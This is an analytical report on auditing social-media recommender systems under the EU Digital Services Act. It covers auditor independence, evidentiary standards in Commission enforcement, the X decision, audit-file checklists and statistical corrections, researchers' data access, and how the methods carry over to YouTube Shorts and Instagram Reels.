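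The danger is that a platform can replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one, as may have happened at X. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than its peers, including on duties that the Commission was investigating. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X responded by hiring another firm, BDO, instead of working to implement FTI's recommendations. In the second round, X received no negative opinions on individual duties. X may have fixed some of the problems, or BDO may have judged them differently, and the opinions alone don't show which. The DSA bars a platform from using the same auditor for more than ten years, but it doesn't stop a platform from dropping a strict one after a year.

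However, auditors that depend on their clients don't always give them favourable reports. Pornhub argued in its 2026 risk assessment that checking every visitor's age would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI, which also audits Pornhub, rejected this reasoning and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

Solarova and colleagues mention rotating firms and publicly funded auditors as possible remedies. A regulator could also assign the auditor and charge the platform for the audit. That would remove the auditor's incentive to please the platform, though the auditor would still depend on the platform's staff to explain how its systems work.

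### What an inside audit can find

Despite these weaknesses, assurance auditors can discover things that outsiders would probably miss. KPMG, for example, found that TikTok's non-profiling option uses location. Outsiders running bots in different countries might have detected an effect of location, but they could not easily have shown which data the system used. The finding does not settle whether TikTok profiles anyone, since some uses of location may be lawful, but a regulator can use it to decide what to ask next.

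Several platforms stopped showing advertisements to minors altogether, but in the second round of audits, auditors found isolated technical faults that had occasionally let some through. An experiment as small as KInIT's would be unlikely to catch such a rare fault. An auditor with access to the delivery records could search for every advertisement shown to an account registered to a minor.

Internal records can also show what the company knew. The information that Wengeler and colleagues say they could not obtain includes ranking teams' experiments and decisions about how to design the choices offered to users. If a platform had tested two versions of its non-profiling switch and kept the one that fewer people could find, an assurance auditor could discover this quickly, while outsiders might never discover it.

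Auditors who have access may not use it well, or may not be able to. For part of the Article 27 audit, KPMG had to ask TikTok to compare its own settings with its own benchmarks. At X, the auditors cut back their planned tests because the experts they needed to consult were unavailable.

### What an algorithmic audit would add

The YouTube audit did not measure how much the settings change the recommendations, but an algorithmic audit could. Auditors could turn profiling off on accounts with different viewing histories and report any remaining difference between their feeds, with its margin of error. They could then use their inside access to look up what data the recommender had received for those accounts, which could show whether it had used a profile even if the feeds did not differ.

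Automated accounts could also repeat the test during the year. Suppose a software change breaks the non-profiling option for 18 days. A test on one random day of the year has about a 5 percent chance of falling within that period. Monthly tests raise the chance to about 60 percent and weekly tests to 100 percent, but each test must still be sensitive enough to detect the fault.

Auditors would need to draw conclusions as carefully as they take measurements. To illustrate their proposal, Solarova and colleagues describe an audit that compares the advertisements shown to minors and adults with the same interests, for example for an hour a day over 20 days. They write that auditors can conclude that the platform is profiling minors if the minors do not receive significantly fewer personalised advertisements than the adults. But the two groups would also receive similar advertisements if the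 platform profiled neither. And if the accounts received only a few advertisements, even a large difference might not be statistically significant, so auditors who collected the least data would be the most likely to accuse a platform of profiling minors.

Solarova and colleagues also rate algorithmic audits as highly independent because outsiders carry them out. Their own research is independent in this way, but a university team hired for a platform's yearly audit would depend on the platform for payment, just as EY does. The European Commission's rules would allow such a team to take part, since several organisations can share an audit and combine their expertise. Each organisation must be independent, and the report must state which part each is responsible for.

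Such a team would also need a threshold for how large an effect of profiling counts as a failure. If the platform set that threshold, as it now defines what a main parameter is, it could choose one its feed was sure to pass. The Commission could prevent this by setting the threshold itself, along with the minimum number of accounts and test dates, and by requiring platforms to publish the measured effect next to the auditor's opinion.

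## What standard of evidence must an audit meet to support enforcement?

The European Commission has not set numerical thresholds, such as a minimum number of accounts, a p-value or a margin of error, for either the yearly audits or its own cases. Article 11 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs the yearly audits, requires relevant, sufficient and reliable evidence. Evidence is sufficient if it gives the auditor reasonable assurance, and the auditor judges whether it is reliable.

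According to Solarova and colleagues, the DSA sets no specific threshold for evidence, and the Commission judges it case by case. They think this leads to inconsistent audits, but warn that very detailed standards might not suit every platform or keep up with changes in the algorithms.

Article 11 applies only to the firms that platforms hire to audit them, so a university team doesn't have to meet it. But if the Commission relies on the team's results, those results will have to withstand objections from the platform's lawyers and perhaps review by judges.

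### What the Commission has to prove

Under Article 73 of the DSA, the Commission adopts a non-compliance decision if it finds that a platform has broken the rules, and otherwise closes the case. The DSA has no separate article on the burden of proof. In competition cases, the EU courts have long held that the Commission must prove the infringement and that the company gets the benefit of any doubt. The courts will probably apply the same rule under the DSA, which has a similar procedure.

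Competition law requires evidence precise and consistent enough to support a firm conviction that the infringement took place. In *JFE Engineering* (2004), a case about a steel tube cartel, the court held that the evidence as a whole must meet this standard, but each item need not. A bot study therefore doesn't have to prove a case alone. Suppose an experiment shows that the effect of "Not interested" fades within days, an internal email shows that engineers knew, and the risk assessment doesn't mention the problem. TikTok might be able to explain away each of these on its own, but together they could be convincing.

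To impose a fine, the Commission must also show that the platform acted intentionally or negligently, which a test of the feed can't establish. Auditors can help by sending the platform their results and recording the date, since the company could then hardly claim it didn't know about the problem.

Article 79 of the DSA protects the company's right to defend itself. The company has at least 14 days to respond to preliminary findings, and the European Commission may base its decision only on objections that the company was able to comment on. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1201* (2023) requires the company to reply in writing, within a page limit, and allows it to submit its own evidence. On request, the company receives every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with other parties' business secrets blacked out.

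Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may normally read the rest of the file without redactions, but may not tell the company what it contains. The Commission's internal documents remain closed to everybody. A study that the Commission relies on will therefore reach people paid to find its mistakes. Researchers who hand over donated viewing histories should warn donors that these outside experts may read them, although the Commission can withhold especially sensitive documents in exceptional cases.

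A platform can then challenge the decision in the EU courts, which can review whether it is lawful and, under Article 81, cancel, reduce or increase a fine. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice said that judges reviewing a decision check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the conclusions. An audit can pass the first two checks and fail the third, for example if the auditors measure a difference correctly but wrongly attribute it to profiling.

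### What each stage requires

The legal test becomes stricter as a case progresses. The right-hand column of the table is an estimate, because the law doesn't specify what kind of study is enough.

| Stage | Legal test | Outside audit that would probably be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 67) | The Commission states the legal basis and purpose | One well-documented anomaly |
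| Opening of proceedings (Article 66) | The Commission suspects a breach | A small audit with control accounts |
| Interim measures (Article 70) | Urgent risk of serious damage, and a breach that seems likely at first sight | A large effect on a serious risk, found by two teams |
| Preliminary findings (Articles 73 and 79) | Objections specific enough for the platform to answer | A complete audit with all its data, which the Commission has checked |
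| Decision (Article 73) | The Commission finds a breach | The same, with the Commission's own tests or internal data |
| Court review | The evidence is accurate and complete, and supports the conclusions | The same evidence, able to withstand expert criticism |

The Commission can use its powers of investigation before it formally opens proceedings, so a first request for information needs little evidence. That seems reasonable, because the platform loses only some staff time to a false alarm at this stage but could lose billions to a mistaken decision.

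Auditors can also take their results to a national regulator, which can ask the Commission to look into a suspected breach. Article 65 requires the regulator to describe the facts, name the provisions concerned and explain why it suspects a breach. An audit report that already has a page covering these points is easier to pass on.

Outside research may also support enforcement through the yearly auditors. Article 10 of the delegated regulation requires them to test algorithmic systems wherever they have "reasonable doubts" about compliance, and those doubts may come from outside information. The article gives official reports and guidance as examples, but the list is not exhaustive. A sound bot study could therefore arguably oblige an auditor such as EY or KPMG to run an experiment it would otherwise have skipped.

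### How the Commission proved its case against X

X was the first platform fined under the DSA, and its case shows what kind of evidence the Commission has considered sufficient. According to *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (European Commission, 2025), the Commission sent X its first formal request for information in October 2023, opened proceedings that December and issued preliminary findings in July 2024. Seventeen months later, it fined X €120 million for deceptive verification badges, a defective advertising library and obstacles to researchers' access to data.

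The first request also asked about Articles 27, 34, 35 and 38, which cover recommenders and systemic risk. The decision covers none of them, perhaps because the other breaches were easier to prove. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the Commission's evidence came from X's answers to its questions, interviews with experts, independent studies and the Commission's own tests.

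The Commission found that X's advertising library took 3 minutes and 20 seconds to produce any report, even an empty one, because the user's browser had to check for a result 100 times at two-second intervals. A French research institute searched the library for advertisements that a sample of users had seen and found only 58 percent of them. The Commission's own research then supported this result.

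These tests have almost no noise, since an advertisement is either in the library or missing. Fabbri concludes that outside researchers could in principle have reached most of the same results, but expects that harder cases, such as those about addictive feeds, may require other methods. A company would have far more grounds to dispute a measured effect of viewing time on a feed.

The decision's table of contents lists X's claims that the evidence was insufficient, that a survey had little value as proof and that the Commission had misinterpreted important items. X also raised the conclusions of its yearly audit, but the Commission still found that X's advertising library broke the rules, so a hired auditor's opinion evidently doesn't bind the Commission.

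A US congressional committee made the decision public in January 2026. The Commission had published it by 22 May, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026). Auditors can now read the decision to see which objections to expect.

Other cases end before anyone rules on the evidence. In December 2025, the European Commission accepted TikTok's binding commitments to fix its advertising library, seven months after issuing preliminary findings. That may be a good result for auditors who want a problem solved, but it does not show whether the evidence would have been enough for a fine.

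### What an audit file should contain

An audit intended for use in enforcement should anticipate the platform's objections. The delegated regulation is a useful model, although it doesn't bind outside researchers. It requires auditors to describe the methods they had planned before the audit began and report any changes. They must choose a representative sample without interference from the platform, taking account of personalisation and of groups such as minors. The following checklist adapts these rules to algorithmic audits.

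| Item | What to record | Objection it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Legal claim | The duty tested, and what result would count against the platform | The law doesn't regulate what you measured |
| Fixed plan | A dated plan with metrics, exclusions and thresholds, plus any later changes | You picked the metric that gave the result you wanted |
| Control accounts | How they match the tested accounts, and the one difference | Something else caused the effect |
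| Noise floor | Results for identical accounts running at the same time | Any two feeds differ that much |
| Sample size | The number of independent accounts, and the smallest effect they could reliably detect | The result is chance |
| Labelling errors | Error rates for each group of accounts | Your model created the difference |
| Logs | Recordings, times, app versions and account names | Your bot malfunctioned |
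| Repetition | Another run with new accounts, ideally by another team | You caught a temporary test or fault |
| Real users | How many people behave like the test accounts | Nobody uses the app this way |

Not every audit needs all nine items. To prove that an app does not save a user's choice of feed, auditors need the legal claim, the logs and some repetition, but they hardly need a noise floor. An audit of how viewing time affects recommendations of sad content needs all nine.

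The plan and the logs are convincing only if nobody could have altered them later. Auditors can calculate a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and publish the codes on the day of recording. They can then keep the recordings private and still prove months later that the files have not changed since. Auditors can also request the platform's own data on the test accounts, as Mosnar and colleagues did, which can show whether the platform registered the bots' actions.

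Repeating an audit strengthens the evidence more when the repeat tests another possible explanation for the result. A second run on the same day rules out little except chance differences between accounts. If another team gets the same result a month later with its own software, the result is much less likely to come from a temporary experiment by the platform or a bug in the first team's code. For a continuing breach, dated repeats also help establish how long it lasted, which affects the fine.

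The last item is the hardest for outsiders, and the Commission has also sought help with it. In August 2025 its DSA enforcement team invited bids to develop "comprehensive user models" of how people interact with recommenders on very large platforms. Fabbri reports that the team wanted to know, among other things, how often users switch to a non-profiling feed, give explicit feedback or change other recommendation settings.

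Good models of user behaviour would help officials defend their test accounts as realistic. Officials could also use them to judge whether a control matters in practice, since a button that works gives little protection if almost nobody presses it. But building these models requires data on real behaviour, and the platforms hold most of it. The Commission can demand usage figures from a platform, so independent models might be most valuable as a check on those figures.

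### How labelling errors change a measured difference

Auditors often report that their model labels, say, 90 percent of videos correctly, but that figure isn't enough to judge a difference between two groups of accounts.

Suppose auditors compare accounts that linger on sad videos with accounts that skip them. Sad videos actually make up 40 percent of the first group's feeds and 20 percent of the second group's. The model that labels the videos recognises 80 percent of the sad ones and wrongly labels 5 percent of the others as sad.

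| | Lingering accounts | Skipping accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Sad videos correctly labelled | 32 of 40 | 16 of 20 |
| Other videos wrongly labelled as sad | 3 of 60 | 4 of 80 |
| Total labelled as sad | 35 | 20 |

The auditors measure a difference of 15 percentage points, although the true one is 20. When the error rates are the same in both groups, the relationship is

measured difference = true difference × (h − f)

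where h is the share of sad videos that the model recognises and f is the share of other videos that it wrongly labels as sad. Here h − f is 0.75, so the auditors can recover the true difference by dividing 15 by 0.75. Adding more accounts would make the figure of 15 more precise, but would not bring it any closer to 20.

The correction also has a margin of error, because the auditors must estimate h and f by having people check some of the labels. If they check 100 sad videos and 200 others, h could plausibly be anywhere from 71 to 87 percent and f from 3 to 9 percent. The true difference could then be between about 18 and 24 points, before the auditors allow for chance differences between accounts.

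Unequal error rates are more dangerous than equal ones. Suppose that 20 percent of the videos in both feeds are sad, and that the model correctly labels 80 percent of those. The lingering accounts also get many slow songs and poems, which confuse the model, so it wrongly labels 15 percent of the other videos in their feeds as sad, compared with 5 percent in the skipping accounts' feeds. The auditors then count 28 sad videos per 100 for the lingering accounts and 20 for the skipping accounts. They report a difference of 8 points where none exists, and adding more accounts would only make it look more certain.

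To find out whether videos are mislabeled more often in one group of accounts than another, people should check the labels on a random sample from each group without knowing which account a video came from. If the error rates differ, the auditors can correct each group's share of videos with a given label before comparing the groups.

Equal error rates shrink the measured difference, so the Commission is being cautious if it relies on the uncorrected 15 points. But a platform might use the same model to argue that an effect is negligible, and then the error works in its favour. If the platform measures a gap of 4 points and the agreed margin is 5, the result falls within the margin, although the true gap is 4 / 0.75, or about 5.3 points.

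### Filling the gaps with internal data

Some gaps remain however careful the auditors are. If accounts with different histories still get different videos after turning profiling off, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the platform used a profile or only removed videos they had already seen. The Commission has several ways to find out:

- Article 40 lets it request the data it needs to assess compliance, and an explanation of how the recommender works and how the company tests it. The Irish regulator can do the same.
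- Article 67 lets it demand information from the platform and from others who may know something, including the firm that did the yearly audit.
- Article 69 lets it inspect premises, copy records and question staff about algorithms.
- Article 72 lets it order access to databases and algorithms, require the platform to keep documents and appoint outside experts.

Under Article 67, the Commission can ask a company for information by simple request or by formal decision. It can fine the company for ignoring a formal decision, but not for ignoring a simple request. It can also fine the company for giving misleading answers to either. Article 68 allows the Commission to interview anyone who consents, such as a former engineer.

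Under Article 72, the Commission can specify the technical means of access. These may include searching databases and receiving data in real time, under the 2023 implementing regulation. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must take into account whether they have had a contract with the platform in the previous 24 months, compared with 12 months under the rule for the yearly auditors.

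An outside audit can make these powers much more effective by helping the Commission ask specific questions. If auditors supply the names of 20 accounts and the exact times of their sessions, the Commission can ask which data the ranking model received in those sessions. The company then has to explain particular results, whereas a question about how its algorithm works invites a long and general answer. But platforms may not keep such detailed logs for long, so auditors should report a serious finding quickly and let the Commission decide whether to order the platform to preserve the records.

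Internal data can also be wrong or incomplete, and comparing it with an audit's results can reveal this. If the platform's records show no use of a profile but the feeds of the audit's bots clearly depend on their histories, either the records or the audit results are misleading, and the Commission can investigate why.

### How researchers get data

Researchers have their own two routes to platform data. Article 40(12) gives them access to data that anybody can see on the platform, such as posts and view counts. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data, but they don't need to work at a university or get a regulator's approval. Article 40(4) allows vetted researchers, who must belong to a research organisation, to request internal data.

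Both routes are only for studying systemic risks, though Article 40(4) also covers the measures platforms take against them. A researcher who wants internal data to check whether a feed complies with Article 38 would have to explain how the check relates to a systemic risk, such as a threat to privacy. That should be possible, but the DSA does not give researchers access for checking compliance in general.

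The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure for internal data, which came into force on 29 October 2025:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, describing the project, the data and how they will protect it.
2. The regulator in the platform's country of establishment has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a request. It can take longer if it gives reasons.
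3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator decides within another 15 days.
4. If the platform still objects, it has five working days to propose mediation, which the regulator may refuse. The mediation must start within 20 working days and last no more than 40.

The process takes more than seven months if everyone uses the full time allowed. An application made on the first day would have reached the platform by late February 2026, unless the regulator needed an extension. The Irish regulator decides on applications concerning TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, even if a researcher applies through the regulator in their own country.

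The data may be worth the wait, because researchers could use it to answer questions that they can't answer with bots. The regulation's examples include individual users' histories of what they saw, the data used to personalise recommendations and the results of A/B tests. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, and researchers may also ask for data that isn't in them. According to the regulation's introduction, commercial considerations are not an automatic reason to refuse.

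The regulator may require researchers to work in a secure environment, possibly run by the platform, from which they can't copy the data. This protects users, but it makes the results harder for others to check once access ends. Researchers who expect to contribute to a case should therefore save their code and describe exactly which data they used. The Commission could then use its own powers to obtain the same data and repeat the analysis.

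Public data should be easier to get, but it often hasn't been. Fabbri reports that X approved no applications before 26 January 2024, five months after the duty took effect for it, and had rejected 95.8 percent of applications by May. It rejected some researchers for being outside the EU, although they were studying risks within it. Successful applicants could collect a million posts a month for six months, a tenth of what Twitter's former academic programme had allowed.

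The Commission also objected to X's ban on scraping, the automatic collection of data from its pages. It considered scraping necessary for research into recommenders. Such bans affect anyone who audits with bots, because they let a platform treat the study itself as a violation of its terms. But the finding concerns qualified researchers and publicly accessible data, so it doesn't clearly protect people who create accounts under invented identities.

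The decision against X was the first non-compliance decision under the DSA (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). X then had 90 working days to present a plan for fixing its advertising library and researchers' access. Article 75 also requires an independent audit of whether X carries out the plan.

X isn't the only platform with this problem. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok put researchers through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. Such cases rest largely on what happened to applicants, so researchers should keep every application, reply and error message, even if they never get the data they applied for.

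### Can the Commission keep its tests secret?

The Commission's own tests of TikTok raise a different access problem. According to Martin, officials told reporters that they had spent two and a half years building "amongst the world's most advanced investigatory infrastructures", but that the specific methods must stay secret so that platforms cannot game them.

A platform could realistically detect an audit and change its behaviour while the audit lasts. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly until it was over. If TikTok knew that the Commission's accounts always watched sad videos for exactly 12 seconds, it could identify those accounts and show them a more varied feed, without changing what ordinary users see.

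But TikTok also needs to be able to find errors in the audit. For example, the Commission's accounts might all have been in a small A/B test, or a script might have watched videos it was supposed to skip. Only TikTok could discover that the accounts were in a test, and it would need the account names and the dates to do so.

Preventing gaming and protecting the platform's right to object conflict less than they seem to, because the Commission can keep its test accounts secret until a test is over and then disclose them. Revealing the names and activity of used accounts gives away little about the next set, as long as officials vary the behaviour. They could also disclose the recordings, labels and calculations behind their findings while keeping future accounts secret.

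The rules on access to the file already allow something similar. TikTok can appoint outside technical experts to examine documents that the company itself may not see. However, an expert who suspects that an A/B test affected the results can't show TikTok's engineers the evidence and ask whether a test explains it. The experts also have only one week after gaining access to request a version of a document that the company may read, and a week is short for analysing 20,000 videos. If the Commission classified its scripts as internal documents, even the experts would not see them.

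Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA* reports that three appeals from X, xAI Holdings and Elon Musk reached the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026. According to a notice published in May by the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), apparently about one of these appeals, the applicant alleges that the Commission relied on undisclosed evidence and denied full access to the file. Brandstätter and Hirst (2026), in *Text of EU's X decision sheds light on ‘rigid’ evidence rules*, expect other companies facing DSA cases to follow the outcome, which will affect how much of its own testing the Commission can withhold.

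Fabbri suspects that the Commission's secrecy comes more from the habits of competition law than from any real risk of revealing business secrets. That may be true of the X case, where outsiders could repeat most of the tests, but it doesn't address the concern that TikTok could game a test of its feed. The Commission could rely less on secret methods by asking an independent laboratory to test the same claim with a published method. If both tests found the same effect, TikTok could examine and repeat one complete experiment, and a fault in the Commission's scripts would be a much less plausible explanation for the result.

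## Do the methods carry over to YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels?

Most of the published methods available to independent laboratories come from research on TikTok, where most viewing happens in one feed. YouTube and Instagram added short videos to services that people already used for other things. Paired accounts and noise floors also work on Shorts and Reels, but auditors have more trouble determining what an account's history contains and which part of it influenced the feed.

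### What auditors can observe

| What an audit needs | TikTok | YouTube Shorts | Instagram Reels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feed that a bot can open in a browser | Yes | Yes | Yes, after logging in |
| Watch time | Bots can log their own; users' files give only start times | Bots can log their own; users' files give only viewing times | Bots can log their own; users' files don't reliably show it |
| Topic labels | Descriptions and hashtags, often incomplete | Titles, with optional hashtags | Captions, with optional hashtags |
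| Downloadable history | Links and times | One list for Shorts and long videos | Generally less detailed |
| Feed without profiling | Popular videos, chosen partly by location | Switching it off empties the homepage | Posts from followed accounts |

Real users' watch time is the least reliable measurement on all three services. Zannettou and colleagues estimate it from the gap before the next video. That method would fail on YouTube, where someone may watch a 40-minute documentary between two Shorts, and on Instagram, where they may read messages between two Reels.

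Before recruiting donors, auditors can compare a test account's history file with the bot's log to see what the file omits, as Mosnar and colleagues did on TikTok.

The non-profiling options differ so much that each service needs its own test, and YouTube may not have a non-profiled feed to compare with the profiled one. EDRi (2026) complained to the Belgian regulator in March that people who switch profiling off get a blank screen and lose their watch history. It wants a real alternative feed that is separate from the history setting and can be reached from the front page or the first level of the menu.

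Article 38 requires an option for each recommender, and the Amsterdam court didn't accept a search page in place of a Reels feed. Both points weaken a defence YouTube could offer, that search and subscriptions still work when the homepage goes blank. The Belgian regulator can't settle the matter, because only the Commission enforces Article 38. In the meantime, auditors can record what happens to the Shorts feed and the suggestions next to a video when the homepage goes blank, since these are recommenders too.

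### Why a clean starting account is harder to build

YouTube may choose Shorts based partly on a user's searches, subscriptions and history of watching long videos. Two accounts used identically on Shorts could therefore get different ones if one had also been used to watch long cooking videos.

Auditors can avoid this by using new accounts that never open anything but Shorts. The result would then describe a rather unusual YouTube user. A better design varies both kinds of history, with several accounts in each of four groups. Suppose it gives these shares of cooking videos in the Shorts feed:

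| | No long cooking videos watched | Long cooking videos watched |
|---|---|---|
| No cooking Shorts watched | 8% | 20% |
| Cooking Shorts watched | 40% | 44% |

Long videos add 12 percentage points for accounts with no interest in cooking Shorts but only 4 for accounts that already watch them, so the auditors can't report a single effect of long videos. They would need all four groups to detect this difference, or 20 accounts per topic at five accounts per group.

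The same design also helps test whether profiling is really off. A platform could stop using a person's Shorts history but still use their searches, and an audit using accounts that only watch Shorts would miss this.

On Instagram, the main difficulty is reproducing an account's social connections. Somebody who opens an account usually follows friends and celebrities, and may upload a contact list or connect a Facebook account. Auditors can skip these steps, but an account that follows nobody is not typical. They could instead give every account the same 100 follows and vary only how long each one watches fitness reels. This would show the effect only for that set of follows, so they should repeat the test with another set. Friends who send each other reels are harder to imitate, because bots that befriend real people raise ethical problems and Instagram can easily spot a network of bots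 that befriend one another.

Cloning accounts might help. Kaplan and colleagues reproduced a TikTok account's interests by copying only its viewing history. On Instagram, auditors would probably also have to copy follows, likes and searches, then compare the clones' feeds with the original's. If the feeds didn't match, the auditors would at least learn that something they hadn't copied was influencing the recommendations.

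### The exploit fraction without hashtags

The exploit fraction, which Vombatkere and colleagues used to estimate how much of a TikTok feed is personalised, relies heavily on shared hashtags, so it is a problem when creators write little. For *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms*, Xue, Nishimine and colleagues (2025) downloaded 4,310 short videos from TikTok, Reels and Shorts. Removing non-English text, emojis, links and tags such as "fyp" and "shorts" left 1,676 captions (39 percent).

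Speech can partly make up for missing information about a video's topic. Le and colleagues' AutoLike system took only the video's link from the TikTok app. A server opened the link, transcribed the sound and gave the transcript and description to a model that scored the topic. This should work for Shorts and Reels wherever the server can open the link. Videos with only music would still need a model that can describe the pictures.

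Auditors could then replace the hashtag conditions with a measure of similarity:

1. Turn the text for each video into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Compare each new video with those of the previous 50 that the user liked.
3. Label the new video "exploit" if its similarity to any of them exceeds a threshold.
4. Put other users' videos in the same positions and count how many get the label by accident.

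The fourth step matters more than it did with hashtags, because accidental matches multiply. If an unrelated video has a chance q of passing the threshold in one comparison, and the comparisons are independent, its chance of passing at least one of n comparisons is

c = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 1 percent, somebody who liked five of the last 50 videos has an accidental rate of about 5 percent. For somebody who liked all 50, it is about 40 percent. Auditors therefore have to calculate c for each user, then correct the exploit fraction E:

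p = (E − c) / (1 − c)

If both users have an exploit fraction of 0.50, the corrected shares are about 47 percent for the first and 17 percent for the second. Without the correction, the feeds would look equally personalised. As with hashtags, both figures are probably underestimates.

For Shorts, auditors can calculate the corrected share twice, first against the user's earlier Shorts and then against everything the user watched or searched for on YouTube. Suppose E rises from 0.30 to 0.45, while c rises from 0.10 to 0.18 because there is more history to match. The corrected share then rises from 22 to 33 percent, so about one Short in nine is connected only to activity outside the Shorts feed. For Reels, it makes sense to count videos from followed accounts separately, because the user has asked for them.

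Auditors should exclude videos without usable text from the calculation. If half of all reels have no usable text and auditors label them "explore", they will measure the fraction of personalised videos as 0.20 when it is really 0.40. Instagram would then look less personalised than TikTok only because its users write shorter captions.

### What researchers have tested so far

Mosnar and colleagues were a little too sweeping in 2025 when they repeated a review's statement that there were no audits of Instagram or YouTube Shorts. In April and May 2023, a team led by Martin Hilbert had created 396 profiles across TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. The profiles represented 8-year-olds, 16-year-olds and 16-year-olds with mental health problems, each as male or female and Black or White. There were 12 conditions, with an average of 33 profiles each, and the team collected recommendations at three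 points in time.

Xue and colleagues later analysed the short videos in this dataset and found that the ones people had rated as problematic or distressing tended to look darker. Some of the distressing videos were ordinary content that could make a viewer anxious. The study looked at what such videos have in common, so it doesn't establish whether the struggling 16-year-olds received more of them than the others did.

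The dataset is also a poor basis for ranking the platforms. Short videos made up 68 percent of the links from TikTok, 50 percent of those from YouTube and 41 percent of those from Instagram, and the researchers discarded the other links. The profiles evidently received other formats as well as Shorts or Reels. By October 2023, 11 percent of the reels had disappeared or become private, compared with about 1 percent of the TikTok videos. A video counted as distressing if at least one coder thought so, a rule that produces higher totals when more coders watch each video.

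In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025) found that recommendations starting from videos on the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's 2024 election drifted from politics towards entertainment. YouTube may be holding political videos back, or the drift may occur because chains of recommendations that start with a rare subject tend to move towards common ones even if the system treats all subjects alike. Testing chains that start from an equally rare but harmless subject, such as beekeeping, would help to separate the two explanations.

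Other new work on YouTube leaves out the Shorts feed. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) tested the homepage, search, autoplay and sidebar in Kyrgyzstan, where parents worry that YouTube teaches their children Russian. Research assistants labelled the language of 10,741 videos. Accounts that had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons were likely to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than new accounts. Auditors who assume that more watching always brings more of the same could mistake such a result for a fault in their bot.

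The same study found that families could reduce the share of Russian videos by letting children share a device with older relatives. A donated YouTube history may therefore reflect several people's tastes.

KInIT's new audit software can run on Shorts, which removes one practical obstacle. For Reels, some of the most detailed evidence now comes from Meta's own experiments.

### What Meta can measure on Reels

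Srinivas, He and colleagues (2026), in *LIGE-GR*, describe how they and other Meta staff changed the ranking of Reels. The existing system combines its predictions for each candidate into a score:

score = w₁ × p(like) + w₂ × p(follow) + w₃ × p(share) + …

Each p is a predicted probability and each w is a weight. The system also predicts whether the user will watch for more than ten seconds. It then adjusts the scores to keep similar videos apart. In one example, a video loses a fixed number of points if the video just before it belongs to the same category, 37 percent of that number if there is one video between them, and 14 percent if there are two. The system returns a list of about ten videos.

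The new version predicts how viewers will react to each video based on the videos already on the list, so it can learn that they like a third recipe in a row less than the first.

A regulator could ask for the weights and the size of the penalties, but these wouldn't reveal how much a user's watch history matters.

The experiments would be more useful. In a seven-day A/B test, 1.5 percent of Instagram users got the new ranking and a control group of the same size kept the old one. Time spent on Reels rose by 1.14 percent and likes by 2.65 percent. Separately, Meta logged what both versions would have shown for the same request, with identical inputs. It analysed 13,197 such pairs from three days:

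| Property of the list | Change under the new ranking |
|---|---|
| Similarity of adjacent videos | −3.68% |
| Longest run on one topic | −4.03% to −4.74% |
| Videos matching the user's known interests | −1.65% |
| Videos from creators the user already knew | −6.23% |

The first row uses cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and equals 1 when the directions are the same. Outsiders could calculate it from a recorded feed, but their numbers wouldn't be comparable with Meta's if they used a different embedding model.

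Paired logs remove the biggest problem for outside auditors, the noise floor they have to subtract, because both lists are for the same person at the same moment. If Meta produced one list with the user's history and one without it, the difference would be the immediate effect of personalisation. Measuring how the feed develops as the user reacts to it would still take an A/B test. The Commission can demand logs that already exist, but it is less clear that it could make Meta create new ones.

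A regulator would also need more data than the paper gives. The paper reports only relative changes, so a 4 percent shorter run could mean 2.9 videos instead of 3, or 7.7 instead of 8. The changes are also averages, but rabbit holes are extreme cases. The typical list could become more varied even if the most repetitive 1 percent of lists stayed the same. Each list has only about ten videos, so a user could get five lists in a row on dieting without any recorded run exceeding ten. The Commission would want absolute figures for whole sessions, broken down by age and by sensitive topic.

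The results also show that variety and viewing time can rise together, and Meta counts both as improvements. A regulator worried about repetition would welcome the added variety, but one worried about compulsive use would want to know whose viewing time increased and at what time of day.

*CLEAR* (2026) reports further live experiments on Reels involving interests that users had declared or suppressed. When the system applied its existing filter and also demoted videos similar to a suppressed interest, that interest came back 11.8 percent less often on the same day and 24.0 percent less often after 28 days. Outsiders have had trouble measuring how long "Not interested" lasts on TikTok, whereas here a company tracked a similar control for four weeks. Again, the figures don't include how often the unwanted topic still appeared.

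The same paper reports that finer control over how much content is shown for each interest lowered a "flooding-days" metric by 15.4 percent. Counting such days requires a threshold for how much of one interest is too much. That threshold would be worth requesting, since TikTok's public risk assessment doesn't give one.

These papers also suggest that some of an outside auditor's test accounts may be part of Meta's own experiments. In a later test of the new ranking, each of two experimental groups contained about 3 percent of users. In an audit with 40 accounts, one or two would probably land in a group of that size, and Meta probably runs more than one experiment at a time. A regulator can ask Meta which test accounts were in which experiments.

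### The findings on Meta and the questions to YouTube

The Commission has already used Meta's internal evidence extensively. On 10 July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) set out two objections. On risk assessment, it said that Meta had not considered how personalised recommendations, autoplay and infinite scroll encourage compulsive use. It also said that Meta had disregarded information about how long minors use the apps at night and how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use.

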